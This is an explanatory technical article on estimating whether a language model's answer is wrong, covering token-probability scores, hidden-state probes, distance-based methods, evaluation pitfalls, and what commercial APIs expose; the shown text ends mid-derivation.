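# Token probabilities and hidden states as signals that a language model's answer is wrong, and what commercial APIs allow

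## What a language model computes and what an outsider can see

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, picking one, and repeating. Chat assistants answer questions in this way, and their answers read fluently whether or not they are true. Uncertainty estimation tries to score how far each answer can be trusted, so that users can check or discard the doubtful ones. Some methods use only the text of the answer. Others use the probabilities of the words the model chose, or its hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers from which it computed those probabilities. Most people reach the strongest models through a company's application programming interface (API), a paid connection over the internet, which returns the text and sometimes a few probabilities, but not the hidden states.

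### From a question to the first word of the answer

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here there would be about seven, one for each word and one for the question mark. The model turns each token into a vector by looking up a row in a learned table. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what a transformer does next. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the question mark can come to reflect "capital" and "Australia". A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position by itself. The layer adds both results to the vector it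 received:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ at one token position after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state. Papers on error detection also call it an internal embedding or an activation.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 48 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The model produces one hidden state per layer for each token, or 196,608 numbers in total. Its vocabulary also happens to have 196,608 tokens.

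Only the last layer's hidden state, at the last position, feeds directly into the choice of the next token. After a rescaling step, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The product is a list of logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

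Suppose the vocabulary held just three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Canberra", 4 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (which sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The natural logarithms of these probabilities, the logprobs, are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. Logits of 15, 14 and 12 would have given the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so nobody can recover the logits' common level from the probabilities. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this property to compress models in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*.

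The model then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the toy model above would answer "Sydney" about one time in four. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of their logprobs. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next in the text, not whether the finished statement is true. For example, a model can split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" even though both name the same city.

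Earlier layers affect the output only through the layers above them, but their hidden states already hold information about it. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate translation map for every layer of eight open models to predict the model's eventual next token from that layer's hidden state. From the first layer on, the map's top prediction was correct at about 20% of positions, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Applying the model's own output matrix to the hidden states recovered almost nothing until the last phase of the computation. Some of that 20% probably reflects common word pairs ("of" often precedes "the"), and the experiment tested whether the maps could predict the model's next token, not whether that token was right. Still, it shows that a hidden state can contain usable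 information in a form that the output step does not pick up.

### The task, and who decides what counts as wrong

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give the task a formal statement. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the model's answer, and $s(y, y_{\text{true}})$ a quality score between 0 and 1 that compares the answer with a reference. The aim is a function $g$ such that

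$$g(x, y) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[s(y, y_{\text{true}}) \mid x, y\right]$$

The function may use the question, the answer and any signals the model produced while answering, but not the reference answer. It takes the model's answer as an input because the same model can reply "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next, and the two replies should get different scores.

To build or test such a function, researchers need a set of answers with correctness labels, which record whether each answer is right or wrong. For some tasks, these labels are easy to produce and fairly reliable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 15,858 questions in 57 subjects, a script compares the chosen letter with the answer key. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses two more tasks of this kind: GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose answers are single numbers, and HumanEval,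 a set of 164 Python exercises. HumanEval's labels come from running the model's code against unit tests, so their reliability depends on how thorough the tests are.

Free-text answers are harder to grade. Exact matching against the reference "Canberra" rejects "It's Canberra." Many papers therefore measure word overlap, with scores such as ROUGE or BLEU, and count an answer as correct above some threshold. Liu and colleagues use 0.3 on ROUGE-1 for question answering, while *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest common sequence of words. Both methods can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Against the one-word reference "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.29, because just one of its six words matches, so a threshold of 0.3 marks it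 wrong. If the reference is that full sentence, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" matches five of the six words and passes with a score of 0.83.

A newer practice is to ask a second language model whether the answer agrees with the reference. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 38.8% used such a model judge, 28.3% used word overlap, 20.9% used exact or near-exact matching and 9.0% used human labelling. Some papers used more than one method. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 had checked those labels against human ones.

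### Scoring the scores

The usual measure of an uncertainty score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a method gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would give 1.0.

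Because AUROC is computed over pairs of answers, one wrong label can lower it a lot. If a careless grading script marks the correct answer scored 0.9 as wrong, perhaps because it was a full sentence, the answers labeled correct now score 0.8 and 0.6, and those labeled wrong score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. Only three of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC drops to 0.5, the level of chance, even though the method hasn't changed.

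Something similar happens with real data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detectors twice, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from a model judge. On real search queries answered by the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, perplexity, a measure computed from the mean logprob, had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE and 0.584 under the judge. (The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower number; as a share of 0.852, the drop is 31%.) The change can also go the other way. For a Llama model on trivia questions, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 under ROUGE to 0.789 under the judge. Three human annotators also checked 200 of the Mistral answers. Measured against their verdicts, the model judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.832, and ROUGE had 0.565. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two labels conflicted,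 so the gap on ordinary answers is probably narrower.

Answer length explains much of the problem. Long answers get lower overlap scores, so any quantity that tracks length will seem to detect errors. In the same experiments, simple statistics of answer length performed comparably to elaborate detectors. This matters for any comparison between probabilities and hidden states, because a classifier trained on hidden states can score well by predicting length and format if its labels partly reflect them.

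Ilia and Aziz tested which uncertainty scores are most affected by labeling errors. They collected human labels for short answers from four open models, about 100 answers for each model and dataset, and ranked seven scores with human and with automated labels. The best scores dropped the most under automated labels. On trivia answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the leading score had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels. Automated judges that agreed well with the humans lowered it by 0.11 on average, and those with moderate agreement lowered it by 0.22. Poor judges could also make a weak score look better. For a Qwen model on the same dataset, the worst of the seven scores gained 0.29. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows experimentally that a researcher can improve a chosen method's rank by picking a label function that favors it.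 When labels are imprecise, an AUROC difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two methods is weak evidence that either is better.

AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which users may care about. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers with that confidence are right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. For example, suppose a method gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 a confidence of 0.6, of which 40 are right. Its confidence is 0.2 too high in both groups. Subtracting 0.2 from every score makes the calibration perfect but leaves AUROC at 0.65 (ties count half). Giving all 200 answers a confidence of 0.55 also makes the calibration perfect, since 110 of them are right, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because identical scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong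 ones.

One signal can rank answers better than another and still be worse calibrated. When Ou and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on trivia, perplexity ranked the answers slightly better than the probability of the whole sequence did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.68. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.74 for perplexity and 0.52 for sequence probability. A developer with some labelled answers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve AUROC. AUROC is therefore the better measure of how much information a signal contains.

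### Three levels of access

Someone who runs an open model on their own machines has white-box access, which means they can see the weights, every hidden state, and the logits of the whole vocabulary. Grey-box access means the text plus token probabilities. APIs normally return these as top-k logprobs, which cover only the k most likely tokens at each position. Black-box access means only the text. For the first token of the answer about Australia, a white-box user of a model the size of Solar Open 2 could inspect 48 vectors and 196,608 logits. A grey-box user might see −0.35 for "Canberra" and −1.35 for "Sydney", and a black-box user would see only the word "Canberra". Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinocchio* that many commercial products are black-box because they return no logprobs.

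Authors use these names differently, so an ordinary API customer may be able to use one paper's "white-box" method but not another's. Liu and colleagues use the three levels as above, and so does *GENUINE* (2025), which notes that hidden-layer features are available only for open models. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), the grey level can include parts of the hidden states. Ou and colleagues have only two levels and count token probabilities as white-box. The software package *UQLM* (2025) has a "white-box" class that uses only token probabilities and works with any API that exposes them.

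The word "embedding" is even more confusing, because the embeddings that several companies sell through their APIs come from a different model than the internal embeddings in the error-detection literature. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, a customer sends a text to a dedicated encoder, text-embedding-3-small or text-embedding-3-large, and receives one vector of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers for the whole text. OpenAI built these encoders to measure how closely texts are related, for search and similar uses, and their knowledge cutoff is September 2021. OpenAI's API reference lists three models for the embeddings endpoint, and none of them is a chat model.

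If a customer sends the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to this endpoint, the returned vector describes the sentence. It would be the same whether the chat model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 or 0.26, and even if the customer had written the sentence. A classifier trained on such vectors may still learn which kinds of question the chat model tends to get wrong, but it is a black-box method because its only input from that model is the text.

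## How probabilities and hidden states become uncertainty scores

For a one-token answer, the token's logprob is already an uncertainty score. Most answers are longer and need a rule for combining their tokens' probabilities into one number. Hidden states are harder to turn into a score because they are vectors of thousands of numbers whose individual meanings aren't known in advance. Methods that use them therefore learn from examples or measure the distances between vectors.

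### Scores from token probabilities

Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gave token $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens. The simplest scores are the product of these probabilities, the average of their logarithms, and the smallest probability. The table gives these scores for three invented answers. Answer A has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, answer B has ten tokens at 0.9 each, and answer C has one token at 0.6.

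| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence logprob | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −1.073 | −1.054 | −0.511 |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.342 | 0.349 | 0.600 |
| Length-normalized (mean) logprob | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.358 | −0.105 | −0.511 |
| Length-normalized probability | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t\right)$ | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Minimum token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

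The scores rank the answers' reliability differently. C has the highest sequence probability, with A and B almost tied. The order is B, A, C by length-normalized probability and B, C, A by minimum token probability.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token, so it penalizes long answers even when each word was nearly certain. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) computed the probability that OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, gave to whole statements. "Humans don't need water" was about 400,000 times as probable as a longer, true sentence about water. Misspelling the basketball player Kevin Durant's surname cut the probability of another true sentence by a factor of about 190 billion.

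Dividing by length removes most of this penalty, but it lets high-probability tokens offset a low one. If answer A had seven more tokens at 0.95 each, its length-normalized probability would rise from 0.70 to 0.87, even though the second token would be just as doubtful. The minimum token probability would stay at 0.4. Whether that is useful depends on the token. A 0.4 on the name of the city is a sign that the answer may be wrong, while a 0.4 on "the" probably means that the sentence could have started another way.

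Papers often report the mean logprob under the name "perplexity". Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean logprob, but *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for the negative mean logprob itself. Both definitions give the same AUROC.

Two more scores take account of the tokens that the model did not choose. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary at one position, and the top-two margin is the gap between the likeliest token and the runner-up:

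$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v), \qquad m_t = p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$$

Margin and entropy can also disagree. Suppose the alternatives to the 0.4 token in answer A were one token at 0.38 and another at 0.22. The margin would be 0.02 and the entropy 1.07. If sixty other tokens had instead shared the remaining probability at 0.01 each, the margin would be 0.39 and the entropy 3.13. The first case is more uncertain by margin, but the second is more uncertain by entropy. To score a whole answer, researchers usually average the values over its tokens or take the worst one.

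Exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but top-k logprobs cover only the k most likely tokens. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) used the 20 most likely tokens and assigned all the remaining probability to one extra token called "other". They note that this probably underestimates the entropy slightly. The error is small or zero when the distribution is peaked, so the case with two rivals keeps its value of 1.07. The error is largest when the model is least sure. In the case with sixty rivals, a user would see only 19 of them, and the estimate would fall from 3.13 to 1.61.

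None of these scores is best on every task, so some researchers compute many and train a classifier to weigh them. Liu and colleagues use 20 features. For the answer's tokens, they take the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the entropies and of the negative logprobs, plus the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities. They then compute the same ten features for the question's tokens. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, uses all 20 to predict whether the answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, they need only five features: the four letters' probabilities in descending order and the entropy over the four.

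*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues, 2024) uses only four features, which it feeds to logistic regression or a small neural network. The first two are the minimum and the mean token probability. The third is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely token and that of the token actually in the answer, $\max_t\,(p_t^{(1)} - p_t)$. The fourth is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely tokens at any position. The third feature is always zero if the probabilities come from the model that wrote the answer and that model always picks its most likely token, but it becomes useful when they come from a second model. Quevedo and colleagues get these probabilities by forced decoding, which means feeding the finished answer to another model token by token and recording the probability it assigns to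 each one.

### Asking the model about its own answer

All the scores so far depend on wording, so two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, get around this with a second question. They give the model the original question and its own proposed answer, followed by two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability that the model then gives to option A:

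$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{A} \mid x,\, y,\, \text{true-or-false question})$$

The score no longer uses the answer's own token probabilities. The method requires one more run of the model over a slightly longer text, and it is grey-box because it uses only text and token probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that, without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. They suspect that models have trouble judging their own answers because those are, almost by definition, answers they find plausible. Consistent with this, answers written by smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on short answers,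 but less on code and on arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning.

Those results are for models trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model further trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant, and its probabilities were badly miscalibrated on several tasks. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 before the softmax largely corrected the miscalibration. For a choice between two options, this changes a probability of 0.9 to 0.71 and leaves AUROC unchanged.

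### What softmax discards

A token can also have a low probability because several tokens would have been right. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to pick a bingo ball. Its picks were all valid, but their average probability was 0.09. When they asked it to roll a six-sided die, it gave "4" a probability of 0.96, although each face of a fair die has a probability of 0.17. These probabilities are weak evidence of whether the model knows what bingo balls or dice are.

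Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, the first token of the most likely name had a probability of only 0.377, because the rest was spread across other presidents' names. The top probability was very high on an unsolved question about the future of the universe, where the model had only one hypothesis to offer. A score based on probability would therefore rate the speculation as more reliable than the common knowledge.

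They trace this to the softmax step. Two candidate tokens with logits of 20 and 18 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two with logits of 30 and 28. In their view the higher pair reflects more evidence from training, and normalization throws that difference away. Their method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), therefore works from the raw logits. It takes the $K$ largest logits at a position as the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. With $\alpha_0$ as their sum and $\psi$ as the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), it computes two quantities:

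$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when the candidate tokens have similar logits. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when all the logits are low, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a lack of knowledge. A comma that many words could replace has high AU and low EU. In their medical example, both were high when the model recommended chromium for diabetes patients. The reliability of a token is $1/(\text{AU}\cdot\text{EU})$, and the reliability of an answer is the average over its least reliable tokens.

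For logits of 20 and 18, AU is 0.679 and EU is 0.050, so the reliability is about 29. For 30 and 28, AU is 0.684 and EU is 0.033, so the reliability is about 44. The method separates the two cases, but AU is close to its two-candidate maximum of 0.693 in both because the formula uses the logits directly. Softmax uses their exponentials, which makes the first token more than seven times as probable as the second in both cases. Most of the difference between the two reliability scores comes from the overall level of the logits.

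How to interpret the level therefore matters, and the theoretical case for reading it as familiarity is weak. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so minimizing the loss doesn't in itself favor higher logits for familiar questions. Ma and colleagues respond that the loss can be split into two parts, one of which penalizes shifts in the logits' scale. But the two parts always sum to the original loss, so if a constant shift raises one, it must lower the other by the same amount. The level could still track familiarity for other reasons, and there is some evidence that it is useful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, LogTokU's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than entropy's for six Llama models. A customer who receives only logprobs can't use LogTokU, because both pairs of logits give the same logprobs, −0.13 and −2.13.

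### Training a probe

No standard formula turns a hidden state into a confidence score, so the usual approach is to collect answers labeled for correctness and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used this approach to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, would solve a programming problem on the first attempt. The data were 444 problems, each attempted once and labeled by unit tests.

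The first decision is which hidden state to use. Di Cicco used the one at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. This gives an early warning but can't distinguish two answers to the same prompt. To score a finished answer, researchers more often use the answer's last token, whose hidden state can draw on everything before it. Liu and colleagues use the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, both from the middle layer. They found that the question's hidden state added little once they had the answer's, and that the question's features alone did worse. Researchers can also average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, which is called pooling. This uses the whole answer but gives filler words the same weight as names and dates.

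A detector's performance also depends on which layer it uses. The last layers specialize in choosing the next token, and many detectors do better with a layer from the middle or third quarter of the model. The best choice varies between models and tasks, so it is safest to tune it. Di Cicco compared layers 29 to 36.

Next comes standardization. Some of the numbers in a hidden state vary much more than others, so the recipe subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

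$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

The means and deviations must come from the training examples only, or information about the test set leaks into the probe.

The vectors are still too long for the number of training examples. With an 80% training split, Di Cicco had about 355 examples of 2,560 numbers each, and a linear classifier with more inputs than examples can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces this risk by replacing the original coordinates with a smaller number of combinations, here as many as it takes to retain 95% of the variation. Liu and colleagues instead keep 300 of the original coordinates, 100 from each of three statistical tests of how strongly a coordinate relates to correctness.

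The classifier itself is usually logistic regression. It multiplies the shortened vector $u$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot u+b)}}$$

Training picks the weights that minimize the following quantity, in which $z_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$-\sum_i \bigl[z_i\log q_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

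The first part punishes confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, and more so when the setting $C$ is small.

The last step is to choose the layer and $C$ without looking at the test questions. Di Cicco set aside 20% of the problems, tried every combination on the other 80% by repeatedly training on four fifths of them and checking on the rest, then scored the best combination on the problems set aside. Picking the layer with the best test result would have inflated the final score. Over 50 random splits, layer 30 won 16 times and layer 29 won 13 times, so neighboring layers were about equally good. In datasets with several answers per question, all the answers to one question should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe can recognize the question.

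Di Cicco also tested whether the probe was only detecting prompt length. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.66. Removing everything in the hidden states that depended linearly on length lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84, so most of the signal remained. The check did not rule out other shortcuts, and a probe could still be detecting a problem's topic or general difficulty.

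Once trained, a linear probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the hidden state. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier sampled 30 answers to each training question and retrained the entire model, along with an added output, to predict the share of answers that would be correct. Current probes don't change the model, so its answers stay the same.

### SAPLMA

Later papers repeatedly use Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) as a baseline. It replaces logistic regression with a small neural network that has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The network takes the language model's hidden state at the last word of a statement and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell trained separate networks for five layers, from the middle to the last, of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B.

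They built a training set of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Most statements came from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gave the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They always trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorizing facts about the test topic.

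To check for memorization in general, they also shuffled the labels at random. Accuracy on the training data was 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones. They concluded that the network lacks the capacity to overfit completely. But the network has about 1.1 million weights and was trained on roughly 5,000 statements, so it could probably memorize them all if it trained for more than five passes through the data.

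These were statements that the model read, but users want to check what it writes. Azaria and Mitchell therefore had OPT-6.7B write 245 statements and asked three people to fact-check them. The best layer was now the 28th instead of the 20th. The network also classified about 70% of the statements as true, when only 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to choose a new cut-off of about 0.88 instead of 0.5, which raised accuracy for the 28th layer from 0.64 to 0.71. So the network's output needed recalibrating when the style of the text changed, even though the language model was the same.

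Papers from 2026 still use SAPLMA, but not always in the same form. *LUMOS* (2026) tries every layer, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data, and uses the final token's hidden state. For multiple-choice questions, it scores each option and chooses the highest. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) averages the hidden states over all tokens. "SAPLMA" results in two papers may therefore come from noticeably different detectors.

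### Probes that learn from disagreement

Labels are the expensive part of a probe, and automated labels are often wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replace them with a quantity that they can compute from the model's own behavior. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to one question differ in meaning. Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers, use a second model to group those with the same meaning, and compute

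$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p(C_k)\log p(C_k)$$

where $p(C_k)$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If six answers are "Canberra" in one wording or another, three are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne", the result is 0.90. If all ten agree, it is 0.

Kossen and colleagues then split these values into two classes, high and low, at the threshold that gives the smallest total squared distance between the values and their class averages. For five questions with values of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 0.9. They have the model write one more answer to each question, with little or no randomness, and record a hidden state either just before the answer begins or at its last token. They train a logistic regression to predict the class from this hidden state.

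Sampling is needed only during training. To score a new question, the probe uses one hidden state, while computing semantic entropy directly would require five to ten answers per question. If the hidden state comes from the earlier of the two positions, the score is available before the model starts its answer.

Kossen and colleagues also argue that semantic entropy should be easier to predict from hidden states than correctness is, because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it. For the same reason, a probe trained on semantic entropy can miss errors that the model makes consistently, which is its main weakness. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, and a perfectly trained probe would give the answer a low uncertainty score. A probe trained on correctness labels might at least learn that the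 model tends to get such questions wrong.

### Distances between hidden states

Mahalanobis distance needs neither labels nor samples. It measures how unusual a hidden state is compared with a reference collection, on the theory that models make more mistakes on unfamiliar material. If $\mu$ is the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary individually and together, the score is

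$$U^{\text{MD}} = (h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

The inverse matrix scales each deviation relative to how much that coordinate usually varies. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 3. A value 3 units from the mean adds 9 to the score in the first coordinate but only 1 in the second.

The technique comes from image classification, where it helps detect inputs unlike the training data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes how to apply it to text, using the last layer's hidden states averaged over the generated tokens. The paper also lists a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a broad background collection such as web text, so that sentences don't get high scores just for being unusual in general.

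But unfamiliarity doesn't always mean error, and these scores have done badly at finding errors in generated text. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that earlier versions did substantially worse than trivial baselines. One difficulty is choosing a reference collection, because a language model's training data are enormous and usually secret, and the model may do poorly on parts of them anyway.

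Vazhentsev and colleagues changed the method in three ways. They compute a distance for every token at every layer before averaging over tokens. Their reference collection contains only tokens from answers that scored well on a quality measure, so a large distance now means that an answer is unlike the model's good answers. Finally, they use PCA to compress the per-layer averages into ten components and train a linear regression to predict answer quality from them, in some versions also using the sequence probability. The result is much closer to a probe than to the original distance, and it requires quality labels both to select the reference tokens and to train the regression.

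EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares a model's answers with each other. They sample $K = 10$ answers to a question and take the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of each. After subtracting from each vector the average of its own coordinates, they multiply every vector with every other to get a $K \times K$ matrix $G$ of similarities. The score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(G+\alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

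Here $I$ is the identity matrix, the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G + \alpha I$, and $\alpha = 0.001$ prevents logarithms of zero. Suppose there are two answers whose vectors have length 1. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.11. If they are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. Answers whose vectors point in different directions therefore get a higher score, meaning more uncertainty. The method resembles semantic entropy, but it uses the model's own vectors instead of a second model that groups answers by meaning.

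EigenScore gives one value for the whole set of answers, so it can't be used to choose among the ten. Like semantic entropy, it also misses errors that the model repeats every time. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such repetition by clipping the top and bottom 0.2% of values in the second-to-last layer while the model is answering, using recent tokens to set the limits. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method called LLM-Check, which takes less computation because it needs only one answer. It computes a similar log-determinant from that answer's token vectors.

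### What each method costs

A probe adds almost no compute once it has been trained on labeled answers. EigenScore can be used without labeled answers, but it takes about ten times the usual compute for every question.

| Method | What it reads | Correctness labels | Added work for each new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob, minimum, entropy, margin | Token probabilities | None | Simple arithmetic |
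| P(True) | Token probabilities | None, or a few for examples in the prompt | One run over the question and answer |
| LogTokU | Raw logits | None | Simple arithmetic |
| Linear probe, SAPLMA | Hidden states | Hundreds to thousands | One small classifier |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None, but ten samples per training question | One small classifier |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states | None, but a reference collection | One distance |
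| Token-level Mahalanobis with regression | Hidden states, sometimes sequence probability | Yes | One distance per token and layer |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | None | Nine or ten more answers |

For a training set of 2,000 questions, an ordinary probe requires 2,000 answers and 2,000 labels. A semantic entropy probe needs no labels, but it requires 22,000 answers, because each question takes ten samples to compare for meaning and one more answer to supply the hidden state. The ordinary probe is cheaper to train when a script can grade the answers, as with unit tests or multiple choice, but if grading takes an expert, the extra computation may well cost less than the expert's time.

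## Theory: what hidden states can reveal that probabilities do not

A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states must contain at least as much information. But at a single position, the complete list of probabilities preserves nearly everything in the last hidden state, and the text of the question and answer determines both. Hidden states can still be more useful in practice, because they contain results of the model's computation that a small classifier couldn't reproduce from the text.

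### From hidden state to probabilities and back

The rescaling step before the output matrix usually divides the last layer's vector $h$ by the root mean square of its coordinates, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. This keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and in some cases adds a learned constant. With $u$ as the result and $W$ as the output matrix,

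$$u = \gamma \odot \text{norm}(h) + \beta, \qquad \log p = \log \text{softmax}(Wu)$$

Two positions with the same $u$ have the same probabilities, so entropy, margin and every other feature of the distribution at a single position are functions of $u$.

The calculation also works in reverse, as Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Softmax subtracts the same number from every logit to get the logprobs, so that number cancels when one logprob is subtracted from another. With $w_i$ as the row of $W$ for token $i$,

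$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot u$$

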